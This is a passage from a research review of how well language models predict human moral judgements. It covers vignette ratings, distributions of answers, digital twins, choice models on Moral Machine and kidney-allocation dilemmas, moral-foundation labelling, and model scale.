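| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

CENTAUR is a version of Llama-3.1 70B fine-tuned on about 10 million answers from 160 psychology experiments. Its developers presented it as able to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. On these vignettes, the extra training made almost no difference.

The results support a weaker claim than the one Schröder and colleagues make. The models clearly underreacted to changes in meaning, but they did not ignore them. Replacing "stray cats" with "rats" moved GPT-4o-mini's rating by 2.4 points in the right direction, which is hard to explain if the model responds only to how similar two sentences look. Llama's ratings moved more than half as far as people's.

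### Were the new vignettes too confusing?

Dillion and colleagues replied in 2026 that many of the new vignettes barely make sense. Besides the rescued tree, Schröder's set includes someone who closes a lift door on an elderly mosquito. If a sentence confuses people, their average rating is a poor standard for judging a model. Some may read the kitten sentence as a mistake and approve of the rescue, while others may take it literally and choose a score near zero, so the average describes neither group.

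The researchers had people rate how confusing Schröder's vignettes were. The new versions scored 2.70 on average and the originals 1.45, and people's moral ratings of the new versions were also more spread out. To test whether these differences explained the models' errors, the researchers calculated how much larger the models' error was on the new version than on the original for each of the 30 pairs. They then used a regression to estimate how large this gap would be if people found both versions equally confusing. Another regression also adjusted for how much people's ratings varied.

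| Adjustment | Estimated gap in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 0.69 to 1.47 |
| Confusion | 0.63 | 0.06 to 1.20 |
| Confusion and variability | 0.44 | −0.21 to 1.08 |

The last interval includes zero, so the remaining gap is not statistically significant. But the interval also reaches 1.08, the estimate before any adjustment. With only 30 pairs, the data are consistent with confusion and disagreement explaining all of the gap or none of it.

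A sentence about an elderly mosquito is so unusual that it both confuses people and is unlike anything in a model's training text. Schröder's theory predicts large errors on such sentences. Adjusting for confusion therefore removes some of the effect the theory predicts, and can't show which explanation is correct, even with more data.

Adjusting for variability raises a similar problem, which Dillion and colleagues acknowledge. Variability in people's ratings may mean that the average is imprecise or that people really disagree about the case. Only imprecision would excuse the model's error, and in Schröder's data it was small. About 187 people rated each version, and the standard deviation for a new version was typically about 2.2, so chance error in the average was around 2.2/√187, or 0.16 points, which is too small to explain a miss of 2.8.

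GPT-4o-mini made its two largest errors on two of the clearest sentences. It missed by 5.2 points on releasing rightfully convicted prisoners and by 5.1 on running the marathon course in order to win. Its third-largest error, 4.5 points, was on the sentence about the mosquito. Neither of the two clearer sentences is gibberish, though people disagreed widely about both, and some may have suspected a trick in the marathon one.

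The stronger part of the reply is a new test, for which Dillion and colleagues rewrote 72 of the 2023 vignettes. The new versions still made sense but changed how much the act helped or harmed, how vulnerable the victim was, or whether the person acted on purpose. Four models' ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.89 to 0.95, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 for the original vignettes. The average error grew by only 0.08 points (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.20). The models had almost certainly not seen the new versions before, so memory of published answers can't explain the result. GPT-4o-mini was one of the four, which suggests that its failures on Schröder's vignettes don't extend to new cases in general.

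Together, the two studies suggest that models predict average ratings about as well for new cases as for old ones when the new cases are ordinary, but much less well when a small change reverses the meaning of a familiar sentence. The newest model in either study is GPT-5, released in August 2025, and much stronger models have come out since.

### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

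A small error on a rewritten vignette doesn't prove that a model responded to the rewriting. If people's ratings barely moved, a model that ignored the change would do just as well. A more direct test compares the size of the changes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, did this with dilemmas in which a person must either follow a moral rule or break it for some benefit. In one, the only way to save hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them. They wrote variants that spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family. For each variant, they calculated

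shift = *p*(break the rule | variant) − *p*(break the rule | original).

Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of a similar size. People responded most to family ties (12 points) and least to the spelled-out consequences (8 points), while the models on average responded most to consequences and least to family ties.

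Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift their answers as people did on the variants. The researchers classed the answers to each dilemma as favouring breaking the rule, favouring following it, or divided. GPT-4o-mini matched people on 65% of the original dilemmas, and its shifts correlated with theirs at 0.28 to 0.50, depending on the type of variant. OpenHermes-2.5, a much smaller open model, matched people on only 35%, yet its shifts correlated with theirs at 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for suffering. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be chance, so these figures are too imprecise to rank the models. They do show why a test on fixed vignettes is a poor guide to what happens when a researcher changes one detail, as most psychology experiments do.

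Models can also react to details that shouldn't matter, as GPT-4.1 did with the forum posts. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* tested this by adding short, irrelevant stories, some pleasant (a picnic), some neutral (getting ready for work) and some unpleasant (a foul smell). In easy dilemmas, where one option was clearly right, the unpleasant stories made Llama-3.2-3B about 30 percentage points less likely to choose the right option. Most of that drop came from adding any story at all, since the unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than the neutral ones did. The mood of the story mattered far more for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. When judging everyday acts from Delphi's Norm Bank, it was 53 points more likely to answer "It's wrong" with an unpleasant story than with a neutral one.

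Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. However, most of the models tested were very small, and GPT-4.1, the only large one in the main comparison, had consistently smaller shifts. The study also compares the models only with themselves, not with people. Some experiments suggest that smells and noise affect how people behave, so a perfect forecast of human ratings might have to include a small effect of this kind, though hardly one as large as 53 points.

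### Replacing participants or preparing to ask them

Dillion and colleagues (2023) proposed that models might stand in for participants in some circumstances, but concluded that human participants were "safe for now". Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, replied that human subjects are indispensable in several ways. Schröder and colleagues relay the reply's practical argument that a researcher who uses a model for a new question must check its answers against human data, and could then simply use the human data.

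This argument is too strong if a small check can support many predictions. Someone with 1,000 vignettes could collect human ratings for 100, use them to correct the model's scale, and predict the other 900. But this works only if the 900 resemble the 100. A check on Schröder's original vignettes would have shown a correlation of 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini and given no warning about the prisoners or the marathon.

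Both sides accept the more modest use of models to try out survey questions before people answer them. Mistakes matter less there because people still answer the questions afterwards. In the 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues, models also estimated how confusing people would find each vignette. The correlation with people's own confusion ratings was 0.31 for GPT-3.5 and 0.81 for GPT-5, so a current model could probably have flagged the elderly mosquito vignette as confusing before anyone had to rate it.

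## Predicting disagreement and individual opinions

An average rating may not match anyone's opinion. Suppose 100 people rate an act from −4 to +4, and 50 answer −3 while the other 50 answer +3. The average is 0, or morally neutral, which nobody chose. A model that predicts 0 gets the average right but is off by 3 points for every person.

An average doesn't show how much people disagree, how groups differ, or what each person thinks, and a model may predict one of these well and the others badly. In the example, everyone who answered −3 might be religious and everyone who answered +3 secular, or each group might be evenly split between the two answers. The overall distribution is the same in both cases, but knowing whether someone is religious helps to predict their answer only in the first.

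### Getting a distribution out of a model

The simplest method is to ask a model the same question many times and count its answers. *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* gave GPT-3.5 a moral questionnaire 1,000 times. The variance of its answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than that of people from 19 populations, depending on the moral domain. Later models also vary less than people do. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and 17% of their answers went to the less popular patient. For eight language models, the figure was between 0.2% and 6%.

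The answers vary so little because of how a model picks its next word. If *zᵢ* is its score for word *i*, it chooses that word with probability

*P*(*i*) = e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σₖ e^(*zₖ*/*T*),

where *T* is a setting called temperature. If "wrong" scores 3 points more than "acceptable" and there are no other options, the model answers "wrong" 95% of the time at *T* = 1 and 82% of the time at *T* = 2. Neither number is an estimate of how many people would say "wrong". Raising the temperature only makes the model choose its less likely answers more often. Repeated sampling is therefore more like questioning one participant over and over than like questioning many participants.

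Researchers can also read these probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with a biased coin and found that the probabilities matched the coin's bias poorly. The models did much better when they described the distribution in words or wrote out 30 flips in a row, so a model can describe a distribution that its own answers don't reproduce.

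This suggests asking the model for the distribution directly. Researchers can ask what share of people would give each answer, or they can ask for the average and standard deviation and then estimate the shares with a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale. In persona prompting, researchers instead ask the model to answer as a person with a stated age, country, religion and so on. They repeat this for many profiles and count the answers.

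### How close is close?

A common measure of fit is total variation distance. If *pₖ* is the share of people who give answer *k* and *qₖ* is the predicted share, then

total variation distance = ½ Σₖ |*pₖ* − *qₖ*|.

It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and equals the share of predicted answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Here is an invented example:

| Answer | People | Prediction A | Prediction B |
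|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 45% | 5% | 35% |
| Neither | 10% | 90% | 30% |
| Acceptable | 45% | 5% | 35% |
| Total variation distance | | 0.80 | 0.20 |

For prediction A, the calculation is ½(0.40 + 0.80 + 0.40) = 0.80. Both predictions have the correct average, but A misses nearly all of the disagreement.

The bell curve also fits evenly split questions poorly, because their answers have two peaks and a bell curve has only one. If we score the answers −1, 0 and 1, people's average is 0 and their standard deviation is 0.95. Even if a model predicted both numbers exactly, the bell curve would still put 57% of people in the middle, for a distance of 0.47.

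Total variation distance does not depend on how far apart two answers are on the scale, so mistaking "wrong" for "neither" counts as much as mistaking it for "acceptable". Researchers often also use the earth mover's distance, which also reflects how many steps each misplaced answer would have to move along the scale.

### Direct questions work better

Dillion and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on their 144 US vignettes. For repeated sampling, they asked each model to rate each vignette 500 times. This was generally among the weakest methods, and asking directly about the distribution usually worked better. The best way to ask depended on the model. GPT-5 did well when it stated the share of people giving each answer, and also when the researchers averaged those shares with a bell curve. GPT-3.5 was poor at stating shares but did well when asked for the average and standard deviation.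 Qwen-3-32B gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 vignettes.

This comparison is slightly unfair to repeated sampling, because the prompt asked for a moral rating rather than the answer of a randomly chosen American. The test on family-values questions from 32 countries was fairer, because the prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant. Repeated sampling was still the worst method on every measure for both GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Persona prompting, which the researchers tried only with Llama, did better than repeated sampling but worse than the best direct questions.

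Asking models directly how much an act divides people still produces large errors, even with GPT-5. Its estimates of the standard deviation for each US vignette correlated at 0.53 with the real values, compared with 0.32 for GPT-3.5.

Human data on related questions may improve predictions. Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, gives the example of predicting what Democrats and Republicans think about the morality of drinking alcohol. The predictions improve if the prompt includes each party's views on religion or drunk driving. But *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) found that adding examples to the prompt did not consistently help. Training a regression on human data to correct the model's stated distributions was more dependable. The correction usually improved predictions even for a dataset left out of its training.

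### Countries and smaller groups

Dillion and colleagues also had the models predict each country's average answer to 36 of the family-values questions. Across all combinations of country and question, the correlation between the predicted and actual averages was 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama. These figures don't show how well the models distinguish between countries, because some statements get much more agreement than others nearly everywhere. A model that gave the same answers for all 32 countries could still have a sizeable correlation.

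Accuracy also varied by country. GPT-4.1's mean squared error ranged from 0.25 to 0.31 for its five best countries, including the United States and Hungary, and from 0.59 to 0.84 for its five worst, including Denmark and Japan. Llama's five best countries included India and South Africa, so the models weren't simply more accurate for Western countries.

A better test of group predictions is whether they are more accurate than the national figure. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) made this comparison on survey questions kept out of training. The total variation distance was 0.056 when the national figure was used for every group and 0.045 with the study's model. The improvement was small, partly because the national figure was already close. The model was better at predicting the direction in which a group differs, scoring 84%. A conventional statistical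 model scored 77%, and a prediction of no difference would have scored 50%.

### From groups to individuals

Even a perfect prediction of the distribution of answers may contain no information about individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that randomly shuffling simulated answers among the people they are supposed to represent would leave the distribution unchanged.

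Personas built from demographic facts predicted individuals' answers poorly in the 32-country study. Dillion and colleagues gave Llama the sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and type of home area of 500 people per country, then had it answer the 36 questions as each person. They could check 547,419 of these predictions against the real person's answer. The correlation was 0.28, so the predictions account for about 8% of the variation in answers (0.28² ≈ 0.08). Even this may overstate how well the personas capture individual differences, because some of the variation is between questions and countries, which a model could predict without distinguishing between two people in the same country.

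A model can predict a country's average opinion well but still make large errors on individual opinions. The persona predictions had some of their largest errors in India and South Africa, two of the countries whose averages Llama had predicted best. This may be because people there disagree with each other more, though the model could also represent them less accurately.

### What an interview adds

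More personal information helps a great deal with some questions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. It asked about their life stories and their views on social issues, and participants also filled in surveys. The researchers then gave a language model different parts of this information and had it predict each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and backgrounds. The revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model from 2026, for everything in this table except the fine-tuned model:

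| Source of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographic facts scored only about one point higher than giving everyone the most common answer. They also tied people's attitudes too closely to their political ideology. The average strength of the correlation between the two was 0.26 among real people but 0.57 in the demographic simulations. Adding the interview and survey answers brought it down to 0.38.

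The fine-tuned model, a much smaller open model called Qwen3.5-27B, learned from other participants' answers to the same questions. A model fine-tuned the same way but given only demographic facts reached just 62.2%, so the model needed both the training and the personal information.

Some of this accuracy doesn't reflect skill at predicting opinions. The survey includes factual questions, and the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten, even after the researchers removed overlapping questions. For about four in ten, the interviews contained clues from which the model could infer the answer. For instance, a full-time student probably doesn't have a workplace supervisor.

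The extra information did not help predict what people did with real money. Participants played five economic games, including one in which a player decides how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic facts, 0.29 with interviews and surveys, and 0.28 when predicting the sample's average choice for everyone. A model given detailed information about people's stated values may therefore still predict their generosity poorly.

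### Digital twins on new questions

Results are much weaker when the new questions have little to do with what the model knows about a person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested "digital twins", which are language models given a particular person's answers to more than 500 questions on subjects including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They ran 19 new studies on topics such as fairness, politics and privacy, with 164 outcomes in total, and compared each person's answers with their twin's.

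The correlation across people averaged only 0.20 for the full twins and 0.145 for personas with demographic facts alone. Accuracy (1 minus the average miss as a fraction of the scale) hardly changed, at 0.748 for the full twins, 0.746 with demographics and 0.734 with no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629.

Peng and colleagues use a small example to show how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic persona might answer 3 for both, while the full twins answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the full twins' answers show which person gave the higher rating.

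The twins did worse on political questions and on those where one answer sounds more socially acceptable, which suggests they may also do poorly at predicting moral judgements. Most of the results come from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not help, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.23.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Park and colleagues used a newer model and predicted broad social attitudes from interviews and surveys about people's lives and attitudes. Peng and colleagues predicted reactions to new experiments, often from personality scores with no obvious connection to those reactions. Wang and colleagues tested whether this mismatch was the problem by adding a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, where party membership should matter. Richer information and newer models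 improved some results in that study, but did not reliably reduce the number of human participants a study would need.

Language models sometimes fail to use relevant information about a person. Dickerson and colleagues used data from 132 people who had each made 40 choices between kidney patients. They put 20 of a person's choices in the prompt and had language models predict the other 20. The models got 51% to 64% right, and most did little better than without the examples. A simple decision tree fitted to the same 20 choices got 77% right, and a small neural network got 82%. These language models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but fitting a simple model is at least worth trying when a researcher has past choices of this kind.

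### How consistent are people?

No model can predict every answer, because people sometimes answer the same question differently. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with moral choices. More than 400 people chose between hypothetical kidney patients in at least three sessions over up to two weeks, and six pairs of patients came up repeatedly. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when each patient had several points in their favour. A model that always predicted a person's usual choice would therefore be right 80% to 94% of the time on these pairs.

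People who made inconsistent choices were harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's choices, and its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Errors for the least stable group also tended to grow with time since training. Some of these people may have been tired or distracted and others may have reconsidered, but their choices alone don't show which.

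Many studies divide a model's accuracy by people's consistency. For the digital twins' dataset, *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports that people's repeated answers agreed 81.7% of the time, by a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. The original twins scored about 72%, or 88% of the human figure. Such ratios sound better than they are. On the General Social Survey, the interview-and-survey simulations reached 92% of people's own consistency, but giving everyone the most common answer would have reached 75%. It is more informative to ask how much of the gap between those two the model closed:

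(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67.

By this measure, the simulations closed about two-thirds of the gap and demographic facts closed about a twentieth.

A model can also predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose someone answers "wrong" to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and "not wrong" otherwise, at random. Two of their answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts "wrong" will be right 90% of the time. Matching a person's own retest score would be impressive, but the model might still have room to improve.

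### Confidence and error

Errors would matter less if models could flag them. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence turn out to be right. Dillion and colleagues asked for confidence on a scale from 1 to 7, which can't be checked in that way, so they tested whether higher confidence went with smaller errors. They also tested whether it went with less disagreement among people. These are the correlations for the US vignettes:

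| Model | Confidence and people's disagreement | Confidence and the model's own error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.22 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.32 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | −0.44 | −0.02 |

The last column would be strongly negative if confidence were a good warning of error. GPT-5's confidence was unrelated to how far its rating was from people's average, and GPT-4o-mini tended to be more confident when it was more wrong. All three models were less confident about acts that divided people. That is useful information, but disagreement is different from error, since a model can correctly predict an average of 0 for an evenly split question or be far off on one where everyone agrees.

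Other results were also mixed. GPT-5's predictions of the whole distribution tended to be more accurate when its confidence was higher (the correlation between confidence and total variation distance was −0.39), perhaps because distributions are easier to predict when most people agree. On the family-values questions, with all countries combined, higher confidence was associated with larger errors for GPT-4.1 and smaller errors for Llama.

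Researchers therefore have to ask some people to find out how wrong a model is. Miller describes prediction-powered inference, in which researchers use a small human sample to correct many model predictions. How many fewer people they need depends on *r*, the correlation between predictions and answers across individuals. Even unlimited predictions can only reduce the variance of the estimated average to 1 − *r*² times its original value. At the twins' average correlation of 0.20, that is 0.96, so a study that needed 1,000 people would still need 960. A correlation of 0.7 would cut the number to 510.

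## Describing what people's moral judgements depend on

Describing what moral judgements depend on means finding out which features of a case change people's verdicts, and by how much. A model can forecast that most people will condemn an act without identifying which features they object to. Researchers measured the effects of such features long before language models existed, mostly with choice models.

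### How a choice model works

A choice model gives every feature a weight. The value *v* of an option is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The probability of choosing option A over option B rises with the difference between their values:

*P*(A) = e^(*v*_A) / (e^(*v*_A) + e^(*v*_B)) = σ(*v*_A − *v*_B).

This is the same function σ that Hendrycks and colleagues used to train a model on ranked pairs.

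Suppose a driverless car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. In this invented example, each person adds 0.8 to the value of sparing a group, and crossing against the signal subtracts 1.0:

| Group A | Group B | *v*_A | *v*_B | Chance of sparing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, crossing legally | One person, crossing legally | 1.6 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Two people, crossing illegally | One person, crossing legally | 0.6 | 0.8 | 45% |
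| Three people, crossing illegally | One person, crossing legally | 1.4 | 0.8 | 65% |

Crossing illegally counts for as much as 1.25 people (1.0/0.8), so one extra person doesn't quite make up for it but two do.

In practice, researchers know the choices and have to work out the weights. They usually use logistic regression, which finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable. This only works if the features vary separately. If every elderly patient in a survey drank heavily and no one else did, a model with all its weight on age would predict choices as well as one with all its weight on drinking, so researchers couldn't tell whether people cared about age or drinking.

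### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine website collected about 40 million decisions on dilemmas like this one. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) call it the largest experiment on moral reasoning ever conducted. The dilemmas combined 20 types of character, including girls, doctors, criminals and dogs, with different crossing signals and car positions. Because the combinations varied so much, researchers can estimate the effect of each factor separately.

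Researchers usually summarise a factor's effect as the average change in the probability of sparing a group when that factor changes. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) reports values for human participants of about 0.6 for sparing humans over pets, 0.6 to 0.7 for a larger group over a smaller one, and 0.5 for the young over the elderly. The first figure means that participants were about 60 percentage points more likely to spare humans than pets. These are worldwide averages, so they don't show differences between cultures.

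### Finding what a simple theory leaves out

Agrawal and colleagues fitted several choice models to the 15.2 million decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. One had a weight for each type of character. Another had only two rules, a penalty for making the car swerve and a penalty for crossing illegally. A hybrid combined the two and had 22 weights in all. They also trained a neural network with more than 3,000 adjustable numbers, which could combine the same information in any way.

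The network predicted new choices slightly better than the hybrid, so the hybrid was missing something. One could look for it in the dilemmas where the hybrid's predictions are furthest from people's choices, but in a large dataset these are often the dilemmas with the worst data. Let *f* be the true pattern of choices, *g* the hybrid's prediction, *y* the recorded choices and *s*² the variance of the noise in them. Then, on average,

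(*y* − *g*)² = (*f* − *g*)² + *s*²,

and only the first term on the right reflects a fault in the theory.

The hybrid's largest error was probably due to a faulty record in the data. In that dilemma, a car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side, and 99.4% of 649 participants were recorded as choosing to kill the people. The hybrid had predicted 11.5%, and in 44 similar dilemmas the figure was between 11.3% and 25.5%.

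Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the hybrid with the network's predictions instead of the raw data. The network, which had learned from millions of choices, predicted a figure of 16.8% for the odd dilemma. In the dilemmas where the hybrid and the network now differed most, people were crossing illegally in front of the car and animals were crossing legally on the other side. In one such dilemma, the hybrid predicted that 70% of participants would kill the people, but only 30% did. The hybrid's penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in value between a human and an animal, but participants mostly saved the human anyway.

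The researchers added a feature for dilemmas that set humans against animals, then one for young against old, and repeated the process until the choice model had caught up with the network:

| Model | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Two rules only | 63.0% |
| Character weights only | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with the added features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The added features improved accuracy by only 1.2 points, but they led to new findings. The choice model had to include a separate feature for choices between criminals and animals, which suggested that people do not extend their usual preference for humans to criminals. In a new experiment, participants saved criminals over dogs 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people over dogs.

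Another added feature suggested that people excuse children who cross illegally alone, but not children who do so with an adult. A second experiment mostly confirmed this. Agrawal and colleagues think that people regard a child alone as too young to know better, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

### Language models and the Moral Machine

Researchers have also put these dilemmas to language models in words. Among the 52 models that bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested, GPT-4 was one of the closest to people. Most of its preferences pointed the same way as theirs but were much stronger:

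| Preference | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 |
| Larger group over smaller | 0.6–0.7 | over 0.9 |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.3–0.4 | 0.6 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fit over overweight people | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The study measures a model's overall distance from people by squaring the difference on each of nine factors, adding the squares and taking the square root. Versions of GPT-4 scored between 0.6 and 0.8, and versions of the newer GPT-4o between 0.9 and 1.0. A model that always chose by coin flip would have no preferences, and its distance would be about 1.1 to 1.2, based on the rounded human figures. GPT-4o agreed with people about the direction of most preferences but was only slightly closer to them than the coin-flipping model would be, because the measure counts a preference that is too strong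 as heavily as one that is too weak by the same amount.

Some of these numbers may not reflect moral preferences. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined the first experiment of this kind, from 2024, and found that its dilemmas between passengers and pedestrians always listed the two options in the same order. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore appear to strongly favour one group over the other. This may partly explain GPT-4's 0.5 for pedestrians.

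Oh and Demberg then balanced the scenarios and varied the prompt's wording without changing its meaning. The largest model in this test, Llama-3.1-70B, gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.6% of dilemmas. It was most consistent about saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Researchers can fit weights even to answers this inconsistent, but those weights partly reflect how the question was laid out.

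### Who gets the kidney?

The kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues used fewer features to describe each patient, which makes the trade-offs easier to see. In one experiment, each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. That gives eight possible patients and 28 pairs. The researchers compared language models' choices on all 28 pairs with those of 289 people.

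People and models agreed on the two patients with the strongest claims and the two with the weakest. Among the other patients, people generally gave age more weight than drinking, while many models did the opposite. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-2.0-Flash always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' age or health. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. People usually favoured the younger patient too, but might choose an older one if the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer.

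A lexicographic rule, named after the order of words in a dictionary, considers other features only to break a tie on the most important one. In a choice model, that feature would need a weight so large that the others combined could never outweigh it. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that people combine values more flexibly than models do.

That conclusion is uncertain, because a group's average choices can suggest trade-offs that none of its members make. Suppose ten people all follow lexicographic rules. Four look at age first, three at drinking, and three at health and then age. If a healthy 30-year-old who drinks heavily competes with a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drinks, seven of the ten choose the younger patient. If the younger patient has also had cancer, only four do. The group seems to weigh age against health, but each person follows a fixed order, as the DeepSeek models do.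 The real participants may well have made trade-offs, but we can't prove it from their combined choices.

Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents, while most people favoured those with more. In cases known to divide people, models put more weight than people did on the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they would work after the transplant, and less on obesity and time spent waiting. Where more than 90% of people agreed, the models agreed with them.

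The researchers also repeated one experiment with the option of flipping a coin. People used this option across nearly all the pairs, but models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it the most of any model, though still far less than people. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that people may flip the coin to avoid responsibility for the outcome, so choosing it doesn't necessarily mean they find the two patients equally deserving.

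Fine-tuning made the models better at predicting people's choices, but not much better at predicting when people would be undecided. The researchers trained four small models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on 10 more. When flipping a coin wasn't an option, the best model, Qwen-3-14B, went from 58.0% to 76.7% correct, about the same as a simple decision tree (77.6%). When it was an option, the fine-tuned models started to use it, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

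### Finding moral concerns in text

Researchers choose the features of a dilemma they design, but they have to identify the features of ordinary text. Many use moral foundations theory, in which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues distinguish several kinds of moral concern, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A classifier labels each concern as present or absent in a text. For example, a post that says people should respect their elders expresses a concern for authority.

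*Large Language Models meet moral values* (Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2025) reviews how methods for detecting moral foundations in text have changed. Some researchers counted words from a list for each foundation. Others trained classifiers on labelled posts, which worked well on similar posts but much worse on other kinds of text. Language models can do the task from a prompt, without being trained on labelled posts. In the study's test on Reddit comments, GPT-4 did best of six models, and results differed between political and everyday topics.

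Any classifier is hard to evaluate because the people who provide the labels disagree. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) reports that annotators agreed on care about 86% of the time for tweets but only about 67% for news articles. These percentages correspond to scores of 0.71 and 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means that two annotators agree half the time.

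One reason is that short posts often only hint at a value. For example, one post asked whether France's president should get rid of "the Algerian dictator" and complained that France had done little for earlier uprisings. No human annotator marked any foundation, but Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, marked care, fairness and authority. The word "dictator" suggests disapproval of how someone uses authority, but it is unclear whether the writer is expressing care for the Algerians.

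Skorski and Landowska deal with disagreement by estimating how reliable each annotator is. Suppose 20% of texts express care, and two annotators each notice it half the time but mark it by mistake in only 5% of other texts. One marks a text and the other doesn't. The two possibilities then have these relative weights:

care present: 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.050
care absent: 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.038

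The probability that the text expresses care is 0.050/0.088, or 57%. A split vote counts in favour of care here because these annotators fail to notice care more often than they report it when it is absent.

By this method, three language models missed an average of 19.4% of the moral content, compared with 52.7% for human annotators, but had more false alarms (16.1% against 10.1%). The models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators. However, the method infers the correct labels from the annotators' own answers, so if it overestimates how much they miss, it will also make models that mark more content as moral look more accurate than they are. Only one independent expert reviewed a sample of the disputed posts, and agreed with the models on most of them.

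Even a correct label shows only what a text expresses. Someone may accuse a colleague of disloyalty when they are really upset about losing money. To find out what people's judgements depend on, researchers still need to vary the cases and see how the judgements change.

### Do larger models agree with people more?

Two recent studies seem to give opposite answers. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations, with between 0.27 billion and about 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models were closer to people. If *D* is the distance from human preferences and *S* is the number of parameters, then roughly

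*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10).

Making a model ten times larger reduces the distance by 21% (a factor of 10^(−0.10), or 0.79). Halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, especially among smaller models.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found the reverse with vignettes that each describe a violation of a single moral foundation. The student who copies exam answers violates fairness, for example, and an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year violates loyalty. The models tended to rate violations of care and fairness as worse than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less bad. For almost every developer, the more capable models were further from the human answers.

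| | Takemoto | Kirgis |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which group should the car spare? | How wrong is this, from 0 to 4? |
| What is compared | The influence of nine factors | Average ratings for each foundation |
| People | Website visitors worldwide | A sample of US adults |
| Models | 75 configurations, compared by size | 21 models, compared within each developer |
| Result | Larger models are closer to people | More capable models are further away |

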